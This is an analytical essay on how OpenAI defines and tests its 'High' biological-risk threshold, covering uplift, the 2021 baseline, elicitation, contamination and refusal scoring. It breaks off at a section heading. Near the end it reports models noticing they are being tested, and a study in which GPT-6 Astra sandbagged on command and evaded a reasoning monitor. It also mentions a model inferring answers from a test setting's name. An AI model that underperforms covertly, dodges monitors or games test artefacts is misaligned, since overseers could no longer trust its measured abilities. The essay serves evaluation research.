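# OpenAI's High biological threshold and the evidence for treating it as met

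## What OpenAI declared in 2025 and the terms needed to follow it

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI released two AI models that it labeled "High" in biology under its own safety policy. OpenAI defines a High model as one that can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Both times, the company said it had no firm proof that the model could do this, but it applied the label as a precaution, along with safeguards meant to keep users from getting such help.

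The first model was ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025. It works through long tasks by itself. It can search the web, compile reports, click through websites in a browser, run code, and read files from services the user connects, such as Google Drive. The label appears in the introduction to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). A system card is a report on a model's safety tests and their results, which the company publishes with the model. OpenAI wrote there that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", and that it had chosen "a precautionary approach".

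GPT-5 followed on 7 August. It combines a fast model for most questions, a slower one that reasons at length about hard questions, and a router that picks between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applies the High label to the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. The company repeated its July statement almost word for word and pointed to ChatGPT agent as the precedent. Its reasons differed somewhat: for ChatGPT agent it had cited an accumulation of small gains, and for GPT-5 it cited readiness for future updates.

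Before either declaration, OpenAI executives told the news site Axios in June that they expected upcoming models to reach this level soon, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI was still using the label in November 2026, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and rated both High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

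### What follows from the label

The label comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company measures dangerous capabilities and which safeguards they call for. OpenAI first published it in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, was in force in the summer of 2025. It covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. It addresses only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

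Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing danger, while a model at Critical introduces a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In biology, a model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can complete the whole production cycle without people when given the right equipment.

OpenAI may release a model that reaches High only if it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It must also protect the model against theft during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be good enough for a model that reaches Critical, so the framework commits it to halt further development at that level until it has.

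ChatGPT agent shows what the High label meant in practice. OpenAI trained the model to refuse every request for help with a weapon, and never to give detailed, usable help on dual-use biology, meaning research that can serve both medicine and weapons. It also built an automatic monitor for all traffic, in which a fast program picks out conversations about biology and a reasoning model then judges whether the user may see the answer. The company bans accounts that seek help with biological threats, and in extreme cases it may notify the police. It planned a less restricted version for vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences.

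OpenAI set the monitor to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible and accepted that it would sometimes block harmless ones, so a biologist with an ordinary question may get a vaguer answer or none. The standard of proof, and how close the evidence came to meeting it, matter because applying the label too early deprives researchers of useful help, while applying it too late means releasing a model that can assist an attacker without the protections written for that case.

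The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, recommends whether to apply the High label. It receives the test results in an internal document called a Capabilities Report. It can then find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group also reviews the safeguards and advises on release. For ChatGPT agent, it recommended treating the model as High and found the safeguards sufficient.

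Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can make it without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions and ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Outside experts may give opinions, but everyone who decides whether an OpenAI model has reached High works for OpenAI or sits on its board.

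### Uplift, novices and tacit knowledge

The central idea in the definition is uplift, which is how much better a person does with the AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have.

Suppose, for example, that twenty people who can cook but have never made bread each try to bake a loaf. Ten may use cookbooks and the web, and the other ten may also use an AI model. Four people in the first group produce a decent loaf, and seven in the second group do. The model's uplift is the difference, three more successes per ten people. The second group's result isn't enough to measure uplift by itself, because some of those bakers would have managed without the model.

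The ten people without the model are the comparison group, and the result depends heavily on what they may use. If they lose their cookbooks and the web, perhaps only one of them succeeds, and the uplift doubles to six loaves in ten although the model is the same. Any claim about uplift therefore has to state what the model is being compared with. In OpenAI's definition, the comparison is with the tools that people had in 2021. In one experiment for the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI gave people a quiz with search engines and other resources but no language model, and a second quiz with access to ChatGPT agent.

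A "novice" in the framework is a person with a basic relevant technical background. The word is easy to misread, and Fortune wrote of people with "no scientific background". A model would have to be much more capable to help those people, because one that helps someone with laboratory training may be of little use to someone who has never held a pipette. OpenAI has kept the narrower meaning, and uses the same words in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document it wrote to meet AI laws in California and the European Union.

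"Expert" has a less settled meaning. In OpenAI's tests, it usually means a scientist with a doctorate in a relevant branch of biology. For one set of questions about laboratory procedures, OpenAI recruited 19 such scientists, each with more than a year of hands-on lab experience.

Much of what separates an expert from a novice is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down. A bread recipe can give the flour and water to the gram and still leave a beginner unsure when the dough has been kneaded enough, which an experienced baker can feel. Laboratory work depends on many skills of this kind. OpenAI wrote test questions on tacit knowledge with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents. They aimed for questions whose answers an outsider could get only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the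 field. They also wrote troubleshooting questions that only someone who had tried the procedure could be expected to answer.

Such questions matter for the High threshold because a person who has all the published instructions can still fail for lack of know-how. But written questions can test only the tacit knowledge that somebody has managed to put into words, and a person who reads the right answer still has to carry it out by hand.

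### How OpenAI tests a model

One of the two ways OpenAI gathers evidence is through automated tests, which the framework calls scalable evaluations. These are sets of questions or tasks, and they need to be quick because OpenAI now improves its models often, sometimes without a major new training run (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Before releasing any model the policy covers, OpenAI runs these tests on it. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance that signals that the model may have reached High or Critical.

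The word "may" matters because automated tests measure stand-ins for the real danger, such as the ability to spot what went wrong in an experiment, and never the making of a threat itself. A poor score on a fair test is therefore good evidence that a model falls short of the threshold, but a high score doesn't settle whether the model has reached it. OpenAI accepts this in its governance framework, writing that some tests can help rule a threshold out but that passing them does not establish that a model has reached it.

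Deep dives are a slower and more expensive check on the automated tests. Specialists may question the model for hours, an outside organisation may run its own assessment, or researchers may study what people achieve in a real laboratory. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI invited seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the model and then fill in a survey. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an outside organisation that works to prevent the misuse of biology, used question sets, longer tasks in which the model acts on its own, a test of what the model refuses, and direct probing by virologists.

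Almost every test compares the model's score with an expert baseline, which is the score that human specialists get on the same questions. The baseline can be the score of the median expert, who is in the middle of the group, or of the 80th percentile expert, who did better than about four fifths of it. OpenAI has used the 80th percentile score as the indicative threshold on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The statement that a model "beats the experts" therefore means little without knowing which expert score was used.

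An expert baseline also differs from a comparison group. The baseline shows how the model's answers rank against a specialist's, while the comparison group shows what people achieve without the model, which is needed to measure uplift. A model could outscore virologists and still give a novice little uplift if the novice did not know what to ask or could not carry out the advice. Conversely, a model well below expert level might help a novice a great deal.

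The other term is the helpful-only model, a version that OpenAI trains not to refuse. The public version declines many questions about dangerous biology, and refusals would count as wrong answers, so testing it would understate the model's ability. SecureBio used a similar "railfree" variant in 2026, which had no biological safeguards in the model or in the systems around it. Scores from such versions describe the model's underlying ability rather than what an ordinary user would get from the product, so a reader of a system card has to check which version each score refers to.

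OpenAI sorts many of its biological test questions by five stages of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Readers need only the names to follow the evidence. The stages help show how broad a test is, because a model may do well at one and badly at another, and a person who wanted to cause harm would need to complete them all.

### The order of the steps

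Judging whether ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 met the definition of High takes several steps, and their order matters because an early mistake undermines the later steps.

1. Read the definition closely, to settle who counts as a novice, which earlier tools to compare the model with, and how much the novice must be able to achieve.
2. Check that the test drew out the model's full ability, and that the model worked out its answers and did not simply find them online.
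3. Compare the model's scores with those of specialists on the same questions about laboratory procedures and troubleshooting.
4. Turn to the outside biologists who spent time with the model, and see whether they found its help accurate and usable.
5. Look for experiments in which novices worked with and without a model, because only these measure uplift directly.
6. Weigh all of this and choose a verdict: the model has not reached the threshold, it has reached it, or the company should treat it as if it had. OpenAI chose the last of these in July and again in August.
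7. Ask whether the definition has the right person in view. The biosecurity experts who advised OpenAI on ChatGPT agent also worried about a model that directly helps experts to create, modify and deploy known threats, and the definition of High does not mention experts at all.

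## How the High threshold is worded and what each clause requires

OpenAI defines High in biology and chemistry in a single sentence in a table in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches High if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI describes a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" and measures the help against "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". The definition gives no figure for how much help counts as meaningful. In the same row of the table, OpenAI gives the risk as more frequent attacks by non-state terrorists using known types of threat.

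### How much help is "meaningful"

To show that a model's help is meaningful, researchers would have to measure uplift among novices, but the framework doesn't specify how much uplift is enough. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, pointed out that the High threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

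Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Whether that meets the definition depends on whether one considers the typical novice, who still fails, or the number of successful attacks, which rises tenfold for the same number of attempts. OpenAI describes the danger as more frequent attacks, which favours counting successes. But a small experiment would almost certainly miss such a gain, because if 30 novices each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the odds that any of them succeeded would be about 3%.

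It is also unclear whether saving time or money is enough to meet the High threshold. In the 2023 version of the framework, OpenAI gave faster learning as a reason for the Medium level, one step below High. Version 2 has no Medium level, but one of its criteria for choosing which dangers to track is that people could not previously have caused the same harm at the same cost, which suggests that a large saving could count.

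OpenAI came closest to explaining "meaningful" in its Frontier Governance Framework, which repeats the High sentence as the second of three tiers and adds examples. A Tier 1 model may gather public information, give step-by-step procedures and solve common laboratory problems. A Tier 2 model gives answers like those of a specialist in conversation, which a non-specialist would struggle to find online or in manuals and which make successful troubleshooting possible. These examples describe the quality of the information, so a researcher could place a model in Tier 2 using only written questions and expert reviewers, without testing novices. Someone applying the High sentence itself would still want to know what novices achieved.

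Other companies' thresholds have the same problem. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, noted that all of its members' thresholds rely on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". Each company has to judge for itself how much help its word implies, and the Forum warned that this makes the companies' findings hard to compare.

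### The comparison with 2021

"Counterfactual" help is another name for uplift, and the baseline year that OpenAI chose, 2021, is the year before it released ChatGPT.

In the earlier baking example, suppose that 20 of 100 beginners can bake a decent loaf with the cookbooks and websites of 2021, 45 can with last year's AI model, and 50 can with a new model. The new model helps 5 more beginners succeed than last year's model did, and 30 more than the 2021 resources did. OpenAI's definition uses the 30, so the help that earlier AI models already gave doesn't raise the baseline for the next one.

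Without a fixed baseline year, a company could release six models that each add 5 loaves, dismiss each gain as too small to matter, and end up with 50 successful loaves where there had been 20. OpenAI said it labelled ChatGPT agent High because of an accumulation of small gains, which fits a fixed baseline well. The Frontier Model Forum gives the same argument for a fixed baseline. If the comparison keeps moving, a new model may look no more dangerous than what is already available, even as the models' absolute abilities grow. But the Forum also notes that a fixed year may become too rigid as the world changes, and it calls the right baseline an open question.

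The fixed definition of High would be a problem if people could freely download models that already gave novices most of the same help. Treating a new model as High would then burden its legitimate users and do little to stop an attacker. OpenAI deals with this by adjusting its safeguards, not the definition. If a rival releases a High model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's.

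The baseline year can decide whether a model meets a threshold. For AI self-improvement, another area in the framework, OpenAI compares a model's help with what its researchers could do in 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, observed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that with a 2021 baseline OpenAI would already have been very close to that threshold in April 2025. OpenAI chose 2021 as the baseline for biology, which makes High easier to reach than a 2024 baseline would.

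OpenAI doesn't explain what counts as a tool available in 2021. Suppose a model explains a technique first published in 2023. If the baseline excludes everything published after 2021, the explanation counts as new help. If 2021 is shorthand for the time before capable AI, the explanation counts for little, because a novice could find the paper with a search engine. The second reading has some support elsewhere in the framework, where OpenAI describes the baseline as existing tools "without access to frontier AI" and gives 2021 only as an example.

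Researchers can't give volunteers the internet of 2021. A comparison group in 2025 or 2026 can search several more years of papers and, unless the researchers block them, answers written by AI. That group will probably do better than novices would have done in 2021, so the experiment will tend to understate uplift as OpenAI defines it. If novices with the model still do clearly better than the comparison group, that is strong evidence of counterfactual help. Even if they don't, the model may have given meaningful help by the 2021 standard.

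The definition also has no time limit. An AI model might make a large difference to a novice over a few weeks, but its advantage would shrink over several years, because a determined novice with unlimited access to the tools of 2021 could complete a degree in that time.

### Who counts as a novice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described the equivalent person as having "basic training in a relevant field" and gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as an example. In version 2, OpenAI changed the phrase to "a basic relevant technical background" and dropped the example. The new phrase could describe a student who has passed one course or a graduate who has spent several terms in a teaching laboratory. It might also cover a nurse or a chemical engineer, depending on what "relevant" means.

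A model might help a graduate a great deal and a student hardly at all, because the graduate already knows how to handle the equipment. Two equally careful teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions by recruiting different novices. A result bears on the threshold only if the researchers report their participants' training.

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, his review of the 2023 version, Mowshowitz doubted that novices could be clearly separated from people with some training. He argued that there was little distance between an average member of the public and someone who had taken one introductory course. He guessed that with GPT-4 and a digital textbook, a few billion people could get through the relevant parts of such a course in six months. His argument is persuasive for knowledge that people can get from reading, but weaker for tacit knowledge, since a textbook and a chatbot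 don't provide lab practice.

### Creating a known threat

Proving directly that a model "enables" novices to create a threat would require novices to make a weapon, an experiment no researcher can run. Researchers instead rely on harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills, or written questions about such work, and then argue that success would carry over to making a weapon. People who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether success would carry over.

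Readers can also disagree about what the novice already has, because OpenAI's definition doesn't state whether the person has a laboratory or money. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that information alone may not get an attacker past practical obstacles such as access to a laboratory and materials. A model that supplies the missing knowledge enables a novice who has both a laboratory and money to succeed. If the novice has neither, the model removes only one of several obstacles, and whether that is enough is a matter of judgement.

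The definition covers only creating a threat, although OpenAI's tests also cover releasing it. A model that helped someone produce a threat but not release it would meet the wording, even though the attack might still fail.

The word "known" excludes newly designed agents, which belong to the Critical level, but it still covers agents ranging from those that could hurt a handful of people to those that could start an epidemic. For Critical, OpenAI specifies a new agent comparable to those in Class A, the highest-risk group in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's classification, but it gives no such benchmark for High. The High threshold is much easier to reach if any documented agent counts than if the agent must be able to cause mass casualties. OpenAI's phrase for the associated danger, "known reference-class threats", suggests a standard set of agents, but the framework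 doesn't list them.

Finally, a model can meet the definition by helping with either biological or chemical threats. OpenAI prioritizes biology tests because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the results as the indicator for both. A model that was much better at chemistry than at biology could therefore meet the definition without the main tests showing it.

### How the wording changed after December 2023

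The beta of 18 December 2023 had four levels and grouped chemical and biological threats with radiological and nuclear ones. In version 2, OpenAI kept two of the levels, rewrote both, and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of areas for further research. The table shows where each kind of ability falls in the beta, version 2 and the Frontier Governance Framework.

| What the model can do | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework |
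|---|---|---|---|
| Match textbooks and search engines | Low | No level | Tier 1 |
| Help existing experts create a known threat | Medium | No level | Tier 1, if the help is minor or "lowers barriers to experts" |
| Enable people with basic training to create a known threat | High | High | Tier 2 |
| Enable an expert to develop a new but less dangerous threat | High | No level | Unclear |
| Enable anyone at all to create a known threat | Critical | No separate level, so High | No separate tier, so Tier 2 |
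| Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | Critical | Critical | Tier 3 |
| Complete the whole production cycle without people | Critical | Critical | Tier 3 |

The beta's Medium level covered help to people who were already experts. OpenAI considered the risk limited because experts already have "significant domain expertise and reputation". One of the beta's sample tests would have measured this help by comparing PhD scientists who used a search engine and a GPT model to those who used only the search engine. A matching test would have done the same with undergraduates. The beta generally compared a model's help to "existing resources", such as textbooks and search engines, without a fixed baseline year.

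In the change log to version 2, OpenAI wrote that it was removing the terms "low" and "medium" because the levels "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This is only partly convincing. Under the beta, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards was Medium or lower. It could keep that limit without the name, because a model below High can still be released. But removing Medium also removed the only level that covered helping experts create known threats, a danger that still worried the biosecurity experts who advised OpenAI on ChatGPT agent.

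None of the log's twelve entries mentions that High no longer covers helping experts with new but less dangerous threats, that "anyone" was removed from Critical, or that the comparison now has a fixed year. OpenAI had included the less dangerous new threats in 2023 as an early warning of catastrophic ones. Mowshowitz told readers not to rely on the log because it was incomplete, and these omissions show that he was right about biology.

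He also regretted losing the lower levels, which had let outsiders track how close models were to High. But he welcomed the new biology thresholds as stronger and more sensible. They are easier to follow, with one test for High and two for Critical. It is harder to see how they are stronger, since High and Critical each cover fewer abilities than before. Only the 2021 baseline makes them stronger.

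The removal of "anyone" also explains a common misreading. Fortune described the danger as help to people with "no scientific background", which OpenAI had called Critical in 2023. Under version 2, a model that could help such people would be High.

### "Severe biological harm" in the system cards

In both system cards, OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", which is a shorter version of the threshold. OpenAI calls this "our defined threshold" for High on one of its 2025 system card pages, as recorded in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' web pages. But the phrase isn't in the table, and in the framework OpenAI reserves "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The beta used the looser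 phrase "many individuals" where version 2 has thousands.

Read literally, the system cards set a higher bar than the table. A novice who made a known agent capable of killing a few dozen people would meet the table's definition but fall far short of severe harm. Harm also requires someone to use the agent, while the table requires only its creation. The cards also omit the year 2021, so a reader would naturally compare the model with whatever is available now. The cards are looser in one respect, because helping a novice is less than enabling one.

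OpenAI could fairly answer that the whole framework concerns severe harm. It defines High as a significant increase in existing ways of causing such harm, and the heading of the table's column on dangers also refers to severe harm. The cards would then only be stating a scale of harm that was already implicit in the table. This seems the better reading of what OpenAI intended, but the difference in wording still affects what its statement establishes. A company can truthfully say it lacks definitive evidence that its model helps novices kill thousands of people while having good evidence that it helps them make something less deadly. The statement in the system cards leaves open whether OpenAI was in that position.

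To meet OpenAI's legal duties, the Frontier Governance Framework also covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would exceed the 50-death mark but would not count as severe harm under the Preparedness Framework.

### How other companies draw the line

The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' biology thresholds as they stood in May 2025. It found broad agreement that the main danger is a model that significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, make or use biological weapons. The thresholds differ in their details, so members could reach different verdicts on the same model.

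Anthropic's equivalent, CBRN-3, concerned significant help to people "with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. Anthropic specified several details that OpenAI's wording left out. It assumed that attackers had funding, up to a year and no specialised expertise at the start, and it compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023. Its next level, CBRN-4, covered substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources and their own expert teams.

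Google DeepMind's definition referred to a "low-resourced actor", which describes the actor's means more than their training, and required a substantial increase in that actor's ability "to cause a mass casualty event". It therefore specified the scale of harm, which OpenAI's table leaves out, and was closer to the phrase in OpenAI's system cards. The wording that the Forum reproduced had no baseline year.

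A model that gave a biology student strong help with a minor agent might meet OpenAI's High threshold but fall below Google's. A model whose help consisted mostly of things anyone could find online by 2023 might also meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's CBRN-3. Microsoft's levels still resembled those in OpenAI's beta framework, with Medium for helping experts with known threats and High for helping experts with new ones.

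### Revisions since April 2025

In version 2, OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year, though a review need not lead to new wording. The High sentence was still in use in August 2026, when cybersecurity prompted the company to plan a larger change to the framework. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached Critical in cybersecurity, applying the version 2 definition almost word for word. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced that it would "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and release. Neither post proposes new wording for biology.

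OpenAI rewrote the framework's biology levels in April 2025, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the framework as mostly dating back to 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, placed Astra at Critical in cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 announcement of version 2 as the framework it was applying. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, still reports its results under "Biological and Chemical", the category that version 2 introduced.

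Any later rewording should be easier to trace than the last one, because the sentence defining the High threshold now also appears in the Frontier Governance Framework, and OpenAI has committed to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days of any material update to that document.

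## Getting a fair score from the model before comparing it with people

A model's test score depends on which version the testers use, which tools they give it, and how they treat questions it refuses or answers it finds online. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean drawing out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation makes the score too low for what the model can do, and leaked answers make it too high.

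### Which version to test

OpenAI released the reasoning model o3 in April 2025, three months before ChatGPT agent. The *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports how two versions of o3 did on written questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat. The version intended for release refused every step that involved operational planning, while the helpful-only version scored above 20% at each stage. The helpful-only score is the relevant one for the High threshold, because a user who got past the released model's refusals would have something closer to that version.

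But a helpful-only model has had extra training, which can change its abilities as well as its willingness to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores for both the ordinary and helpful-only versions on several tests of the Critical threshold. One test asks the model to predict how small changes to a human protein affect its function. The ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, where 1 would be perfect. On another test, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, 0.45 against 0.42. For the protein test, OpenAI reported the higher figure, which is sensible when the aim is to find the most a model can do.

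OpenAI adjusted GPT-6 Astra's scores on the four High tests for refusals instead of reporting helpful-only scores. In July 2025 it had tested a helpful-only ChatGPT agent on two of those tests, so the 2025 and 2026 figures come from different kinds of model.

### Tools, prompts and time

OpenAI also varies the prompts and the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. These changes don't always help. On a test of tacit knowledge, web access raised the o3 release candidate's score by 7% but did not raise the score of o4-mini, a smaller model released with it.

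OpenAI ran its biology tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting in which GPT-5 works on a problem along several lines in parallel, because the extra computing can raise scores and the model was already near the High threshold.

SecureBio's 2025 trial of ChatGPT agent shows how easily elicitation can fail. Its staff typed questions into the ChatGPT interface by hand. Partway through, the agent stopped searching and reasoning at length and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. It scored below o3 on two sets of questions, according to OpenAI's ChatGPT agent card. Without the note about the change, a reader would have concluded that the agent knew less than o3.

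OpenAI calls its results a "lower bound" because a model that fails a task with one prompt, set of tools and time limit may still be able to do it. OpenAI lists more prompting, further training, longer runs and different scaffolding as things that might bring out more capability.

### Answers found on the web

ChatGPT agent can use a browser, so testing it without one would understate how much it can help users. But with a browser, the model may find the answer to a test question and copy it. OpenAI calls this contamination, because the score then no longer measures the model's ability to solve the problem.

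Some searching is a useful skill rather than contamination. SecureBio picked ten very hard biology questions that depend mainly on finding the right publications, and ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Finding the right publications would help a novice, but finding the answers to a published quiz would not, because a real failed experiment has no answer key.

ProtocolQA Open-Ended, a set of 108 questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, shows most clearly how an unfair score can distort the comparison with people. The median expert scored 42%. In April 2025, OpenAI reported 43% for the helpful-only o3 with browsing, the only model tested that did not score below the median. OpenAI warned at the time that some contamination might remain because it had adapted the questions from a public dataset that people discuss online.

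In July, OpenAI published a lower score for the same version of o3 and attributed the drop to further removal of leaked answers. Every model in the new comparison, including o3, scored below 42%.

One percentage point on this test is about one question. OpenAI did not define High as beating the median expert. If it had, o3 would have met the definition in April and missed it in July, with no change in the model. The Safety Advisory Group knew about the 43% score in April and still found that o3 was below High. That finding did not depend on whether the score was above or below 42%, so the correction did not change it.

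The correction mattered more for the comparison between models. ChatGPT agent had the highest score in July, but it too was below 42%. The agent's score was lower than o3's old score but higher than o3's corrected score. OpenAI's case for the High label relied on small improvements like this, which are reliable only if both models' scores have been properly cleaned.

Turning off browsing avoids the problem, and for some tests OpenAI reports only scores obtained that way. The other remedy is to use unpublished questions, like the tacit-knowledge set OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific. But even private tests can leak clues about their answers. OpenAI retired one in 2026 partly because some interim versions of its models had inferred that each problem had exactly one right answer from the name of a setting in the test software, which included "single_true".

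### Questions the model refuses

If testers use a version that refuses some questions, they have to decide how to mark the refusals. Suppose two models would each get 50 out of 100 questions right if they answered them all. The only difference is that the later model has had stricter safety training, and the questions each model refuses are neither easier nor harder than the rest.

| | Earlier model | Later model |
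|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 4 | 30 |
| Correct answers | 48 of 96 | 35 of 70 |
| Score if refusals count as wrong | 48% | 35% |
| Score if refusals are left out | 50% | 50% |
| Score if refusals count as successes | 52% | 65% |

Ability is the same in both columns, but the last row rises by 13 points. If the threshold were 60%, the later model would cross it only because it refused more often.

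OpenAI uses the method in the last row, counting refusals as successes to get a cautious upper limit on what the model would have scored had it answered. GPT-6 Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the High tests, and OpenAI attributed the very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability.

On the tacit-knowledge test, GPT-6 Astra passed the indicative threshold of 80% only after the adjustment, which raised its score from 63% to 90%. On a 60-question test, those scores equal 38 and 54 correct answers, so OpenAI credited the model with 16 answers that it had not fully given. The model would have needed to get 10 of those 16 right to reach the threshold. That is plausible, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, but the questions it refused may differ from the ones it answered. A helpful-only score would have shown whether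 the model could reach the threshold without the adjustment.

The other three High tests have the same result under either method. GPT-6 Astra scored above the threshold on two of them without any adjustment. On the third, ProtocolQA Open-Ended, it scored 45% even when every refusal was counted as a success, below the required 54%.

SecureBio leaves refused questions out, as in the middle scoring row of the table. This gives a fair score in the invented example only because the refusals fall evenly across easy and hard questions. If the later model had refused mostly hard questions, and could have answered just 5 of the 30, it would have got 45 of the remaining 70 right and scored 64%, despite being able to answer only 50 of the 100 questions. Different methods can therefore give different scores for much the same performance. On SecureBio's virology questions, OpenAI reported 56% for GPT-6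 Astra without an adjustment and 63% with one, while SecureBio's own figure for a pre-release version was 58%.

Refusals have also become harder to recognise. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to give "safe-completions", which answer a sensitive question in general terms and leave out the usable detail. A grader could mistake such an answer for ignorance. On the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI counts these partial answers as successes too, so the adjusted score depends on how well it detects them.

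In late 2026, SecureBio found that refusal rates can differ widely between variants of a model while their knowledge stays nearly the same. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the external biology filters switched off, refused 2% of the requests in one hazardous test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. But the four variants that SecureBio ran on its virology questions all scored between about 59% and 62%.

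OpenAI's "upper bound" for refusals is compatible with its "lower bound" for results. The upper bound accounts only for the points that a model lost by refusing on that run of the test. Better prompts or tools could still raise the score above it, so GPT-6 Astra's 45% on ProtocolQA Open-Ended does not prove that the model can't reach 54%.

### What the confidence intervals cover

In its 2025 cards, OpenAI used a method called the bootstrap to calculate 95% confidence intervals for the chance that a model gets a question right in one attempt. The model attempts each question several times. A computer then builds a new set of results by drawing at random from those attempts, allowing repeats, and scores it. It repeats this many times, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores.

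This captures how much a model's results vary between attempts at the same problem, but not all the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. OpenAI acknowledged that its intervals can be too narrow for small tests, especially when a model has made few attempts at a question and nearly always passes or nearly always fails it. If a model fails a question four times out of four, every draw will contain only failures, and the calculation will show no uncertainty for that question. But a model with a 20% chance of success would fail four times in a row about 41% of the time.

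If the 108 questions in ProtocolQA Open-Ended were a random sample of all such laboratory problems, a score of 43% would have a margin of error of up to roughly 9 points either way. Some of that error cancels out when the model is compared with experts who answered the same questions. But the expert median is also uncertain, because it comes from only 19 scientists, and one or two different recruits could have moved it by more than a point.

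Intervals of this kind don't cover errors from leaked answers, weak prompts or the treatment of refusals. These errors push scores in one direction, and running the test more often doesn't reduce them. The fall in o3's score came from such an error.

### Models that recognise a test

Recent models are also harder to score fairly because their written reasoning often mentions that they may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found such remarks in 41% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, GPT-6 Astra's figure was 51%. Those tests concerned deception and sabotage, so they don't show how often this happens in biology tests.

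OpenAI wrote that when a model reasons about how it will be graded, testers can treat the results much like contaminated ones. In a capability test, the concern is that the model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging and which would lower its score rather than raise it as contamination does.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform, or sandbag, without being noticed. When OpenAI told the model to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed the same drop. OpenAI then had another model check their reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the checker caught nearly all of Sol's cases but fewer than 11% of GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if GPT-6 Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely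 be unable to catch it reliably". The experiment shows that the models can sandbag when told to, but gives no evidence that they do so on their own.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worried that GPT-6.2 Astra might be sandbagging. OpenAI had reported more signs of test awareness in it than in GPT-6 Astra, and its scores on the High biology tests had dipped slightly. He added that his worry came more from a general concern than from the scores. SecureBio's results for the same model are evidence against sandbagging. The model scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on virology and human pathogens, and lower on general molecular biology and a test of highly specialised knowledge. A model hiding dangerous knowledge would be more likely to show the opposite pattern.

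Sandbagging only lowers scores, so it could not lead OpenAI to apply the High label by mistake, but it could lead the company to miss a threshold that a model had reached. For models that OpenAI already treats as High, the finding most exposed to this error is that they fall short of Critical, because that finding rests on low scores.

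## Tests of protocol knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting

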